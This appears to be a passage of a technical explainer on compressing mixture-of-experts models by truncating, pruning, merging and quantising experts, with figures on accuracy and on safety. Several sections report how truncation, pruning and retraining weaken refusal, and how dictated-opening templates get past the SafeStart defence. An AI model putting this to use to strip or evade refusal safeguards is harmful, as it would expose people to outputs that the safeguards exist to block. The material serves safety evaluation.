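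The speed figures come from fixed batches in which every answer was 256 tokens long. When requests to Qwen1.5-MoE arrived at random times, one to four per second, SafeStart kept 60% to 65% of the speed gained by truncation. Protecting 32 tokens instead of eight would make the model slower, and protecting only the first would make it slightly faster. On the new requests, protecting one token removed 81% of the rise, and protecting eight removed 90%.

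SafeStart also worked with more complex methods, such as LExI, which chooses the number of experts separately for each layer. On a different set of 448 requests, LExI raised OLMoE's harmful compliance rate from 15.6% to 46.4%, and SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%.

SafeStart protects only the opening, so templates that move the decision later can get around it. On Ling-lite with a dictated opening, the rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points with truncation alone. Something similar may have happened on Qwen1.5-MoE when the template hid the harmful request among other tasks. There, the rate rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart but did not rise with truncation alone. Potraghloo and colleagues did not test prompts designed specifically to defeat SafeStart. The largest model they tested has 57 billion parameters, far fewer than Qwen3.5.

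The extra time should be small for a model that streams its experts from a drive. By the earlier estimate, flash-moe would generate about 2 tokens per second with all ten experts and 3.9 with four, so using all ten for the first eight tokens would add about two seconds to a 300-token answer that takes 77 seconds. But the existing patch is for vLLM, covers only single-turn conversations, and doesn't support vLLM's routines for quantised experts. Most people who run large MoE models at home use quantised experts, so they can't use SafeStart as it stands. They could still keep the trained number of experts and accept the lower speed.

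## Removing or merging experts permanently

Running fewer experts per token doesn't make the file smaller. Expert pruning does, because it deletes some experts for good, and so does expert merging, which replaces several experts with one. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose routed experts hold about 387 billion weights, the savings would be:

| Share of routed experts removed | Weights left | Size at 4 bits per weight |
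|---|---|---|
| none | 397 billion | 199 GB |
| 25% | 300 billion | 150 GB |
| 50% | 204 billion | 102 GB |
| 75% | 107 billion | 54 GB |

The router still picks ten experts per layer, now from a smaller set, so each token uses as many weights as before. The model runs faster only if more of it fits in fast memory. Stevens ran a pruned, 150-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on his laptop.

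### How REAP chooses what to delete

REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) comes from the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by how much it adds to its layer's output when it runs:

1. The program runs the full model on calibration text, a sample that stands in for the text the model will later process. For models of up to 110 billion parameters, this is 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens.
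2. Whenever an expert j runs, the program multiplies its routing weight gⱼ by the length of its output vector, ‖fⱼ‖.
3. It averages these products over the tokens for which the expert ran. This average is the expert's score.
4. In each layer, it deletes the 25% or 50% of experts with the lowest scores. There is no retraining.

The third step protects rarely used specialists. Suppose one expert runs for 5,000 calibration tokens with an average product of 0.2, and another for only 50 tokens with an average of 0.9. Pruning by frequency would delete the second expert, while REAP would delete the first. When Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, its average coding score fell from 63.6% to 61.9% with REAP and to 1.0% with frequency-based pruning.

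### The case against merging

Merging combines experts, so each one contributes to the compressed model. The M-SMoE method groups experts that receive similar scores from the router, and HC-SMoE groups experts with similar average outputs. Both then average the weights within each group and give the merged expert the sum of the group's routing weights.

Suppose the router gives experts i and j weights of 0.4 and 0.1 for one token, and 0.1 and 0.4 for another. The merged expert gets 0.5 both times. If it is an even blend of the two, it adds roughly 0.25fᵢ + 0.25fⱼ for both tokens, although the full model would use mostly expert i for one and mostly expert j for the other. Lasby and colleagues treat the experts as linear functions, which is a simplification, and get a squared error of

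(gᵢ + gⱼ)² · (r − α)² · ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

where r is expert i's share of the pair's routing weight and α its share of the blend. In the example, r is 0.8 for one token and 0.2 for the other, while α has to be the same for both. The error therefore can't disappear unless the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts are identical.

Pruning has no effect in a layer on tokens that weren't going to use the deleted expert, apart from possible changes to the routing weights. For the other tokens, the next-best expert i takes the place of the deleted expert j. The main part of the resulting error is at most

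gⱼ · (‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

The expert that replaces a pruned one varies from token to token, so REAP focuses on the part of the pruning error it can measure in advance, gⱼ‖fⱼ‖, which is the pruned expert's router weight times the norm of its output. Lasby and colleagues don't claim that pruning is better for every model. They expect merging to do worst in models with many small experts, because the routers in those models vary the mix of experts most.

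Pruning affects the routing weights differently from truncation because the router selects another expert in place of a pruned one. Suppose a model doesn't rescale its weights and the chosen experts score 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Pruning deletes the expert with 0.10, along with unchosen experts whose scores add up to 0.15, and the router selects an expert with 0.04 as the replacement. The softmax now covers only the remaining experts, which had 0.75 of the total, so the four weights become 0.40, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.05. Their sum, the gate mass, rises from 0.65 to 0.79, whereas truncation would lower it. We therefore can't infer the effect of pruning from the finding that a lower gate mass weakens refusal.

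Errors in one layer also change the vectors that later routers receive. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) used 100 questions to compare Qwen3-30B-A3B's routing before and after compression. With both pruning and merging, the compressed model's choice of experts differed more from the original's in deeper layers. The paper recommends recalibrating the router after changing the experts.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice and generation tasks

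Merging had looked better than pruning in earlier work, which mostly used multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to write anything. Lasby and colleagues added coding, mathematics and creative writing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average scores were:

| Version | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| 25% removed, REAP | 55.1 | 80.4 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
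| 25% removed, HC-SMoE | 50.5 | 49.7 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| 50% removed, REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| 50% removed, HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| 50% removed, M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |

HC-SMoE has the best multiple-choice score at both levels, but it can barely write a story when half the experts are gone. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) describes the same difference between the two kinds of test. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), by two employees of the web-hosting company Hostinger, also favours pruning for multilingual tasks from the company's own products.

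The rows for REAP look better than any single copy would because the scores in each row come from different copies. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on code for the coding tests, on stories for creative writing and on mathematics problems for mathematics. A copy calibrated on a mixture of these texts scored lower. Coding scores collapsed when copies were calibrated on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, and some copies scored 0% because they no longer produced coherent text.

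Larger models tolerated pruning better in coding, but not in everything:

| Model and share removed by REAP | Coding | Tool use, overall | Tool use over several turns | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, none | 63.6 | 69.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 25% | 62.4 | 69.8 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 50% | 61.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2, none | 63.1 | 66.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
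| Kimi-K2, 25% | 64.0 | 63.5 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| Kimi-K2, 50% | 62.4 | 56.4 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

Lasby and colleagues describe 50% compression as near-lossless for coding, which is fair. But Kimi-K2 loses more than half its score on multi-turn tool use, so someone running it as an agent would notice the difference.

### Learning whether to prune, merge or absorb

REAP deletes the same share of experts in every layer and never merges. Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, instead let an optimiser decide how many experts each layer keeps and what happens to each removed expert. It has three options:

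- Prune: the expert disappears, and the router can no longer pick it.
- Merge: the expert's weights move a surviving expert's weights part of the way towards its own, and the router can no longer pick it.
- Absorb: the expert's weights disappear, but the router can still pick its slot. A survivor then processes the token instead and receives some of the removed expert's routing weight.

For a removed expert e and a survivor r, the new routing weight and the new expert weights are

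G′ᵣ = Gᵣ + αGₑ

θ′ᵣ = θᵣ + β(θₑ − θᵣ)

If the router picks a survivor with a routing weight of 0.3 and a removed expert with a routing weight of 0.2, α = 0.5 raises the survivor's routing weight to 0.4. With β = 0.25, the survivor's parameters move a quarter of the way towards those of the removed expert. Pruning corresponds to α = β = 0. A removed expert can be both merged and absorbed.

The optimiser starts from REAP's scores and adjusts these coefficients so that the compressed model predicts the next token of the calibration text as the original does. At first, experts can be partly present. In a later stage, each one is either kept or removed, and the total must match the target exactly. This takes four to eight GPU hours per model, while most of the other methods take minutes.

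Irureta and colleagues report average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 34.4%. The DPMA figures are for the variant that can divide a removed expert's routing weight among three survivors:

| Model | Original | DPMA, 25% removed | DPMA, 50% | DPMA, 75% | REAP, 50% | HC-SMoE, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 65.3 | 57.9 | 46.9 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 65.8 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 49.1 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
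| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.0 | 71.3 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

DPMA beats both other methods on every model when half the experts are lost. Even so, OLMoE keeps only about 40% of its margin over guessing, while Qwen3 keeps about 84%. When a quarter of the experts are lost, REAP does slightly better than DPMA on OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE.

The best treatment of a removed expert seems to depend on the model. When DPMA removed half the experts, it simply pruned 86% of them on Qwen3 but only 8% on OLMoE, where it absorbed most of the rest. Absorption can slow the model because a token may use more experts. On OLMoE, the average rose from 8 to 9.3 experts per token. A second variant avoids this by passing each removed expert's routing weight to a single remaining expert, but it is slightly less accurate.

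Irureta and colleagues tested text prediction and multiple-choice accuracy, where merging had already done well, but not long answers. Their results therefore don't settle whether pruning or merging is better. They also provide little evidence about refusal, because refusal tests require the model to generate text.

### Tests of safety after removal

Neither Lasby and colleagues nor Irureta and colleagues report a refusal test. Another pruning paper, *RAZOR* (2026), warns that removing experts can change safety-related responses even when task scores hold up, and recommends separate safety tests before deploying a pruned model.

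Lasby and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-30B-A3B with those of copies that had lost half their experts. All the copies stayed close to the original at the start of an answer and drifted away later. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, so a small change there could leave refusal intact. But the prompts were coding questions from a collection they also use for calibration, and a copy may behave quite differently on a harmful request.

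If pruning weakens refusal at the start of an answer, SafeStart can't restore it, because a pruned file no longer contains all the trained experts.

The most direct study is by Szentmiklossy (2026), who presented *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* as a poster at a symposium during the ICML machine-learning conference. It covers Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and compares expert pruning and merging with quantisation and with weight sparsity, which sets individual weights to zero. The study also varies the proportion of safety data, presumably in the calibration text. The abstract reports these results without figures:

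- The effects of removing or merging experts depended strongly on the safety data.
- HC-SMoE merging produced the least stable results overall.
- Quantisation was generally more stable but still changed behaviour, and weight sparsity could cause substantial shifts.
- Some heavily pruned copies looked less erratic on selected fairness benchmarks, although their answers to matched prompts had drifted further from the baseline model's.

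That last result may be misleading, because a model can look unbiased when it has only lost ability. If a test asks which of two people in a story is the criminal, a model that answers at random will name both groups equally often. The abstract doesn't say whether this explains the result, but the possibility makes it worth reading the answers as well as the scores. Without figures, the study supports a warning about expert compression but doesn't show how much less often a particular copy would refuse.

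*Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) reports scores on three tests, which it calls diagnostic proxies rather than a comprehensive safety evaluation. On average, compression lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, from 85.3% to 76.1%. TruthfulQA fell from 42.1% to 36.5%. ToxiGen, which uses hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, fell from 81.2% to 70.8%.

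The paper also examines training after compression, which is meant to restore lost abilities. This training can restore hazardous knowledge too, as measured by the WMDP test, and stereotyped associations, as measured by CrowS-Pairs. A compressed copy that scores low on a dangerous-capability test may therefore score higher after someone retrains it, so it needs to be tested again.

The clearest figures on refusal itself come from *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), which removed whole layers, rather than experts, from small language models. Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family. Afterwards, they refused between 29% and 51%. A phrase-matching program counted the refusals and agreed with a human labeller on 92% of 240 sampled responses.

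The choice of retraining text then made a large difference to refusals. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety data reproduced this behaviour. A method that assigned no tokens to safety data produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Removing layers is cruder than removing experts, so the size of these changes may not carry over to REAP or DPMA.

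### Whether refusal depends on a few experts

Potraghloo and colleagues note that several groups report that refusal in MoE models depends on a small set of experts and routers. If so, pruning just a few experts could remove most of a model's refusals. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such "safety experts" explain refusal in general.

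Marbut and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE. In GPT-OSS-20B, a few experts seem to specialise in harmful requests if we count only the highest-scoring expert for each token, but most of this apparent concentration disappeared when they counted all four experts that the model runs per token. Counting all four matters because the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. GPT-OSS-20B was also the only one of the three models in which routing statistics helped predict which experts would be useful for influencing refusal. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the model, with part of it outside the experts.

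Marbut and colleagues didn't delete any experts, so their work doesn't show that pruning is harmless. They suggest that some experts may detect harmful requests while others produce the refusal, and that their routing statistics may mainly pick up the experts that do the detecting. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from the groups measuring different things.

Under the two views, pruning would do different kinds of damage when the calibration text contains few harmful requests. Suppose refusal depends on five experts that rarely run on ordinary text. Frequency-based pruning would probably delete them. REAP would be more likely to keep them if the text contained even a few harmful requests that made them run, though scores averaged over so few tokens are unreliable. Without any such requests, their scores would not reflect their role in refusal. If they then survived only by chance,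 all five would remain about 24% of the time after 25% pruning and 3% of the time after 50% pruning. Two copies of the same size could therefore behave very differently, and protecting those five experts would prevent this.

If refusal is spread over many experts, there is no small group of experts to protect. Each deletion would remove a little of it, and the damage would probably grow with the share of experts removed. The part of refusal outside the experts would remain, but it would work on altered vectors. Calibration text would matter here too, because it determines which outputs the pruned model preserves. The collapse in coding after calibration on web pages shows that a model can lose an ability almost completely when the calibration text doesn't represent it, and refusal could be lost in the same way.

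For most models, DPMA's calibration text is 32 passages from C4, about 33,000 tokens of web pages. The optimiser's objective is to preserve the model's predictions on those pages, and it includes no specific reward for refusing a harmful request in a chat.

Adding harmful requests and the full model's refusals to the calibration text therefore makes sense on either view. Szentmiklossy's finding that the results depend on safety data also supports this, though the abstract doesn't say what proportion works best. Marbut and colleagues' evidence suggests that checking whether supposed safety experts remain wouldn't be enough, so whoever prunes a model should also test its answers to harmful requests that weren't in the calibration text.

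## How expert weights are quantised

Quantisation keeps every expert and stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about as much space as deleting three quarters of the experts would. It also reduces the data the program reads for each token, which pruning doesn't do, but it changes nearly every weight a little.

### Rounding to a grid

The program splits the weights into groups and rounds each group to its own evenly spaced grid. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, give the usual formula. For b bits per weight,

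Δ = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

z = −round(min / Δ) − 2ᵇ⁻¹

q = round(w / Δ + z)

ŵ = Δ · (q − z)

Here w is the original weight, max and min are the largest and smallest weights in the group, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid points. The file stores the whole number q for each weight, and Δ and z once per group. z only shifts q into the range that b bits can represent, which is −8 to 7 for 4 bits. When the model runs, the program computes ŵ and uses it in place of w.

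Suppose a group consists of −0.62, −0.17, 0.09 and 0.88. The range is 1.5, so the grid points are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.5 apart at 2 bits:

| Original weight | Stored number, 4 bits | Rounded weight, 4 bits | Stored number, 2 bits | Rounded weight, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −8 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −0.17 | −4 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 |

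The largest error is 0.03 at 4 bits and 0.17 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the two middle weights both become zero, although they had opposite signs.

One extreme weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If the last weight were 3.88 instead of 0.88, the 4-bit grid points would be 0.3 apart instead of 0.1. Programs therefore use small groups, often of 16 to 128 weights, although this means storing more scales.

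The grid's values can be unevenly spaced. The 4-bit floating-point grid, FP4, consists of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, all multiplied by the group's scale (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*). The values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. MXFP4, an industry standard, combines this grid with one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

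### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point minimises the error in the weights, but not the error in the layer's output. Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, are designed to preserve the output. Both first run the model on calibration text and record each matrix's inputs.

GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error so far. Suppose the allowed values are multiples of 0.3, two weights are both 0.4, and their inputs are usually equal. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value gives 0.3 twice, for a sum of 0.6 instead of 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.1 to the second, which then rounds from 0.5 to 0.6. The sum is now 0.9, so the error is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

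AWQ gives priority to weights whose inputs tend to be large, because errors in those weights matter most. It multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. For example, doubling a weight of 0.40 gives 0.80, which rounds to 0.9. With the input halved, this acts like a weight of 0.45, so the error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, as long as the larger weight doesn't widen the spacing of the group's grid.

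A third method, HQQ, uses no calibration text and is designed only to reproduce the weights. It accounts less precisely for what the model will do, but it can't favour one kind of text over another.

GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads, and one GGUF file can use different quantisation methods for different parts of a model. Q8_0 stores each weight in 8 bits and adds a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which makes 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K and Q2_K work on blocks of 256 weights and round the scales too, and they need about 4.5 and 2.6 bits per weight respectively. IQ2_XXS replaces each group of eight weights with the best match from a fixed table of patterns, which takes about 2.1 bits per weight.

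Calibration is optional for most of these formats. The person making the file can supply an importance matrix, or imatrix, which records how large each input typically was on the calibration text. The program uses it to keep rounding errors smaller in the weights that multiply large inputs. Two GGUF files with the same format and size can therefore contain different weights, depending on whether their makers used calibration text and which text they chose.

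### What "4-bit" leaves open

Lee and colleagues report that the developer's 4-bit release of Kimi-K2.5 takes up about 595 GB. The model's trillion parameters would take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, and the scales and higher-precision parts account for the rest.

The choice of 4-bit grid also affects quality. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded OLMoE to 4 bits with two grids, FP4 and NF4, whose points suit weights that follow a bell curve. Negative log-likelihood, a prediction error that rises when the model gives less probability to the actual next token, rose by 0.087 with NF4 and 0.114 with FP4. This means the model gave the right token about 8% less probability on average with NF4 and 11% less with FP4.

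The loss can also affect one ability and not others. Lee and colleagues tested NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which also rounds the activations. It matched the original's score of 89.5% on the multiple-choice MMLU, but its score on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution, fell from 85.1% to 78.9%.

Models labelled as quantised sometimes contain unquantised experts. Sakthivel and colleagues found that newer versions of Hugging Face's transformers library pack the experts in a form that bitsandbytes, a popular quantisation library, skips. A user who asked for a quantised model got one with quantised attention weights but unquantised experts, and saw no error message. Checking the model's memory use would reveal this.

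### Why experts get the fewest bits

In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward layers hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The other 2.1 billion take about 4 GB at 16 bits each. Quantising them to the same precision as the experts would save about 3 GB from the 65 GB file.

Saving those 3 GB could do a lot of damage, because every token passes through attention and the router, while each routed expert processes only a small share of the tokens. People who compress these models therefore usually keep attention, routers and shared experts at 8 or 16 bits and round only the routed experts heavily. The early layers might also be worth keeping at higher precision. When Sakthivel and colleagues rounded only the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers, prediction error rose 91% as much as when they rounded all 16.

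### Calibration for rarely chosen experts

GPTQ can only fit an expert to the tokens that the router sends there. People often run it on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B runs ten of 512 experts in each layer, so the average expert would receive about 5,100 tokens, and an expert that the router picks a tenth as often would receive about 500. GPTQ uses estimates of how the inputs vary together, and each input vector has 4,096 numbers, so 500 examples are far too few. If an expert receives no tokens, GPTQ can only round each weight to the nearest quantised value.

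Using more text during compression helps. Lee and colleagues compressed the same model with 8,192 passages of 4,096 tokens each, which gave the average expert about 655,000 tokens. But if the text contains no examples of what an expert specialises in, adding more of the same text doesn't solve the problem.

### Giving some experts more bits

If some experts tolerate rounding better than others, it makes sense to store them at different precisions. This requires a way to decide which experts should get more bits.

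An earlier method, PMQ, measures how much rounding changes each expert's output and multiplies this by how often and how strongly the router uses the expert. Popular experts therefore tend to get more bits. Chowdhury and colleagues argue for nearly the opposite. They say an expert that learned an uncommon feature produces weaker outputs, so the same amount of rounding noise is more likely to obscure them. They prove this for a network with a single MoE layer that sorts sequences into two classes. If the uncommon features occur in 20% of the training examples, the experts for the common features can use 2 fewer bits than the experts for the uncommon ones.

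Real models are much more complicated, so this proof is mainly a motivation for their method:

1. Rank the experts by the length of their router vector (the row of the router matrix that produces the expert's score). Experts with short vectors come first, because short vectors tend to belong to experts that learned less common features.
2. Move an expert up if its weights vary much more than those of the experts above it, because a wide spread makes the grid coarse.
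3. Store the experts at the top of the list at 3 bits, those in the middle at 2 and those at the bottom at 1, in proportions that give the desired average.

This takes almost no computation, while PMQ needs 37 minutes and 110 GB of GPU memory for Mixtral-8x7B. On that model, both methods beat giving every expert 2 bits:

| Bits per expert weight | Memory | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
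| 16 | 96.8 GB | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| 3 for every expert | 19.3 GB | 64.8% | 70.9% |
| 2.5 on average, Chowdhury and colleagues | 16.1 GB | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| 2.5 on average, PMQ | 16.1 GB | 54.1% | 67.5% |
| 2 on average, Chowdhury and colleagues | 13.1 GB | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| 2 on average, PMQ | 13.1 GB | 48.6% | 62.8% |
| 2 for every expert | 13.1 GB | 42.8% | 58.7% |

The mixed 2.5-bit version scores 15 points higher on MMLU than the uniform 2-bit one, but it is 3 GB larger. At the same size, mixing adds about 7.5 points. Somebody with room for 19.3 GB would still do better with 3 bits for every expert.

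Two rules that favour almost opposite kinds of expert score within a point of each other on average, which makes me doubt that the theory about uncommon features explains most of the gain. The tests of the separate steps add to this doubt. At an average of 2.5 bits, ranking experts only by how much their weights vary gave 67.9%, and adding the router vectors raised this to 68.4%. Using the router vectors alone gave 49.8%, because some experts with widely spread weights ended up at 1 bit. Moving just 11 of Mixtral's 256 experts up the list fixed this. A few badly rounded experts can apparently ruin a model, so avoiding them may matter more than identifying the important ones among the rest.

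The new rule does make the model faster, because it gives fewer bits to the experts that run most often. With offloading, more of those experts should also fit in the cache.

All eight tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so they may understate the damage to longer answers. A larger model isn't necessarily more robust to quantisation. Mixtral-8x22B scored 23.2% on MMLU with every expert quantised to 2 bits, which is no better than guessing.

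### When rounding changes which experts run

Rounding alters the router's scores in two ways. The program may round the router's own weights, and the rounded layers before the router pass it slightly different vectors. Like arithmetic noise, either change can swap two experts with nearly equal scores.

Sakthivel and colleagues measured how often quantisation changes which experts are selected by running 100 exam-style prompts through three models at 16 bits and at 4 bits. On OLMoE, which selects eight experts per token in each layer, an average of 0.53 experts changed. The average was 0.80 out of eight on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.47 out of six on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Nearly all the swaps on OLMoE involved experts ranked near the selection cutoff, and the highest-ranked experts almost never changed.

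Across 16 ways of quantising OLMoE, the versions with more swaps also had larger prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.91. It would be easy to conclude that the swaps cause the damage. To test this, they recorded which experts the 4-bit model chose and then forced the 16-bit model to use the same ones:

| Weights | Experts chosen by | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | the 16-bit model | 2.2767 |
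| 16-bit | the 4-bit model | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit | the 4-bit model | 2.3633 |

The changed expert choices alone account for 2.7% of the increase in error. The rest comes from the rounded weights. As a check, forcing the 16-bit model to repeat its own choices left the error exactly the same. So the ninth-best expert seems to be a good substitute for the eighth, and the error and the number of changed choices rise together because coarser rounding increases both.

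Leaving OLMoE's routers at 16 bits reduced the swaps by a fifth, but error rose by 0.098 instead of 0.087. The routers are so small that keeping them at 16 bits takes almost no extra memory, but this result doesn't suggest that doing so improves the model.

The experiment with forced choices covers only OLMoE and one quantisation library. It measures the average error on fixed text, so it doesn't show what happens when errors build up over a long answer. It also doesn't rule out an effect on refusal, which can depend on one or two tokens that hardly affect an average. Still, a swap should do less harm than the truncation that made OLMoE more compliant, because a swap replaces an expert's contribution with another of nearly equal weight rather than removing it.

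### Below 3 bits: MoESQ and endless answers

MoESQ, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, sets half of the weights to zero and rounds the rest. It divides each group of eight neighbouring weights into four pairs, sets two of the pairs to zero and stores the other four weights in FP4. Those four weights take 16 bits, recording which pairs were kept takes 4, and the group's share of an 8-bit scale for 32 weights is 2. The total is 22 bits for eight weights, or 2.75 bits per weight. At that size, the routed experts of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would take 133 GB.

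There are six ways to keep two pairs out of four. MoESQ starts from a version made with a GPTQ-like method and gives each of the six patterns an adjustable probability. It then adjusts the probabilities and the weights together to reduce the error in the expert's output, and gradually concentrates the probability on one pattern. Errors count for more on tokens where the router gives the expert more weight. The process took 19 hours for Qwen3.5 and 28 for Kimi-K2.5 on eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre GPUs.

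The table compares MoESQ with three other methods in the same 2.75-bit format. The averages cover six tests, most of them multiple-choice, and AIME25 is competition mathematics:

| | Qwen3.5, average | Qwen3.5, GSM8K | Kimi-K2.5, average | Kimi-K2.5, AIME25 | AIME25 answers that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| MoESQ | 75.2% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 84.7% | 6.3% |
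| OBR | 73.7% | 65.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| SGPTQ | 70.9% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 68.3% | 15.3% |
| JSQ | 63.0% | 4.6% | 67.6% | 7.3% | 88.3% |

Answers were limited to 65,536 tokens, and most of the JSQ version's answers reached that limit because the model kept repeating itself. Asked for the remainder when dividing 54 by 6, the MoESQ version answered in 281 characters. The JSQ version found the right answer early but then wrote 260,474 characters without stopping. At flash-moe's speed, an answer that reaches the limit would take about four hours.

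JSQ's average of 67.6% on Kimi-K2.5 gives little warning of this. It looks like the score of a weaker model that still works.

The comparison somewhat favours MoESQ, which used far more calibration text and computation than the other methods. Those methods were designed mainly for dense models, and Lee and colleagues left out a step of OBR that their GPU code couldn't run. They also measured the loops only on Kimi-K2.5 and don't claim that JSQ always causes them.

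Pruning did slightly better than MoESQ on the same six tests. A copy of Kimi-K2.5 with half its experts removed by REAP and the rest kept at their original 4 bits averaged 80.8% and took up less space. But those tests don't include multi-turn tool use, which declined most when Lasby and colleagues pruned the related Kimi-K2.

### Models released at low precision

Some developers now round the weights themselves, before they finish training. In quantisation-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the training program updates a more precise copy. The model can then learn to compensate for the rounding, which isn't possible when somebody rounds a finished model.

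OpenAI used this method in the last stage of training gpt-oss, after the model had learned to predict text. According to the model card, OpenAI rounded the experts to MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version run on a single 80 GB GPU. OpenAI also ran all its evaluations with the experts in MXFP4, according to its notes for the released weights. The 4-bit version of gpt-oss is therefore the full model, and a user who runs it unchanged has the same weights that OpenAI tested.

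Converting these weights to 16 bits doesn't make the model more accurate. Each MXFP4 value fits exactly into a 16-bit number, so the conversion loses nothing, but it can't add detail that the model never had. NVIDIA notes that the reference program makes this conversion for its calculations anyway. Some other copies keep the experts as released but round the values to 8 bits in the tables that convert tokens to vectors.

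DeepSeek-V4-Flash also comes with its routed experts in MXFP4. According to Unsloth, they make up 96% of the model, and the rest is in 8-bit or 16-bit formats. GGUF supports MXFP4, so Unsloth can copy the experts bit for bit, and it describes the resulting file as lossless. The file's name contains "Q8", although nearly all its weights are stored in about 4 bits. For a model like this, the number in a file name may be a poor guide to how much the copy differs from the original.

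### DwarfStar's 2-bit experts

A 2-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rounds weights that DeepSeek had already rounded to 4 bits. The best-known copy belongs to DwarfStar, a program for running this model on a single machine. Its developer, antirez, writes that 96 or 128 GB of RAM is enough to run it.

The main file in antirez's repository is named "IQ2XXS-w2Q2K-AProjQ8-SExpQ8-OutQ8", after the formats used for its weights. Two of each expert's three matrices are in IQ2_XXS and the third is in Q2_K, for an average of about 2.25 bits per weight. The attention matrices, the shared experts and the output layer are in Q8_0. The router stays at 16 bits, according to the description of *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a set of replacement files for the same program. The main file is 81 GiB (87 GB), or 2.4 bits per weight across the whole model.

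antirez reports that the model works extremely well with this recipe. He uses it for serious tasks that he would otherwise give to Claude or GPT, which he hadn't done with any local model before. That is useful as the experience of a skilled programmer, but it isn't a measurement, and the same post lists quality benchmarks among the things he hoped the project would turn to next.

Calibrating on chat text seems to have made a noticeable difference. The uploader of the replacement files writes that the original 2-bit version, which used no calibration text, had become worse at calling tools and following instructions. Recomputing the experts with an importance matrix from chat conversations restored both, according to the uploader, who gives no figures. The file in antirez's repository now also has "chat-v2-imatrix" in its name, so it probably uses the same calibration. The older and newer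 files have the same number of bits per weight, so a user can't tell from that number which one calls tools reliably.

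## What safety tests of quantised models have found

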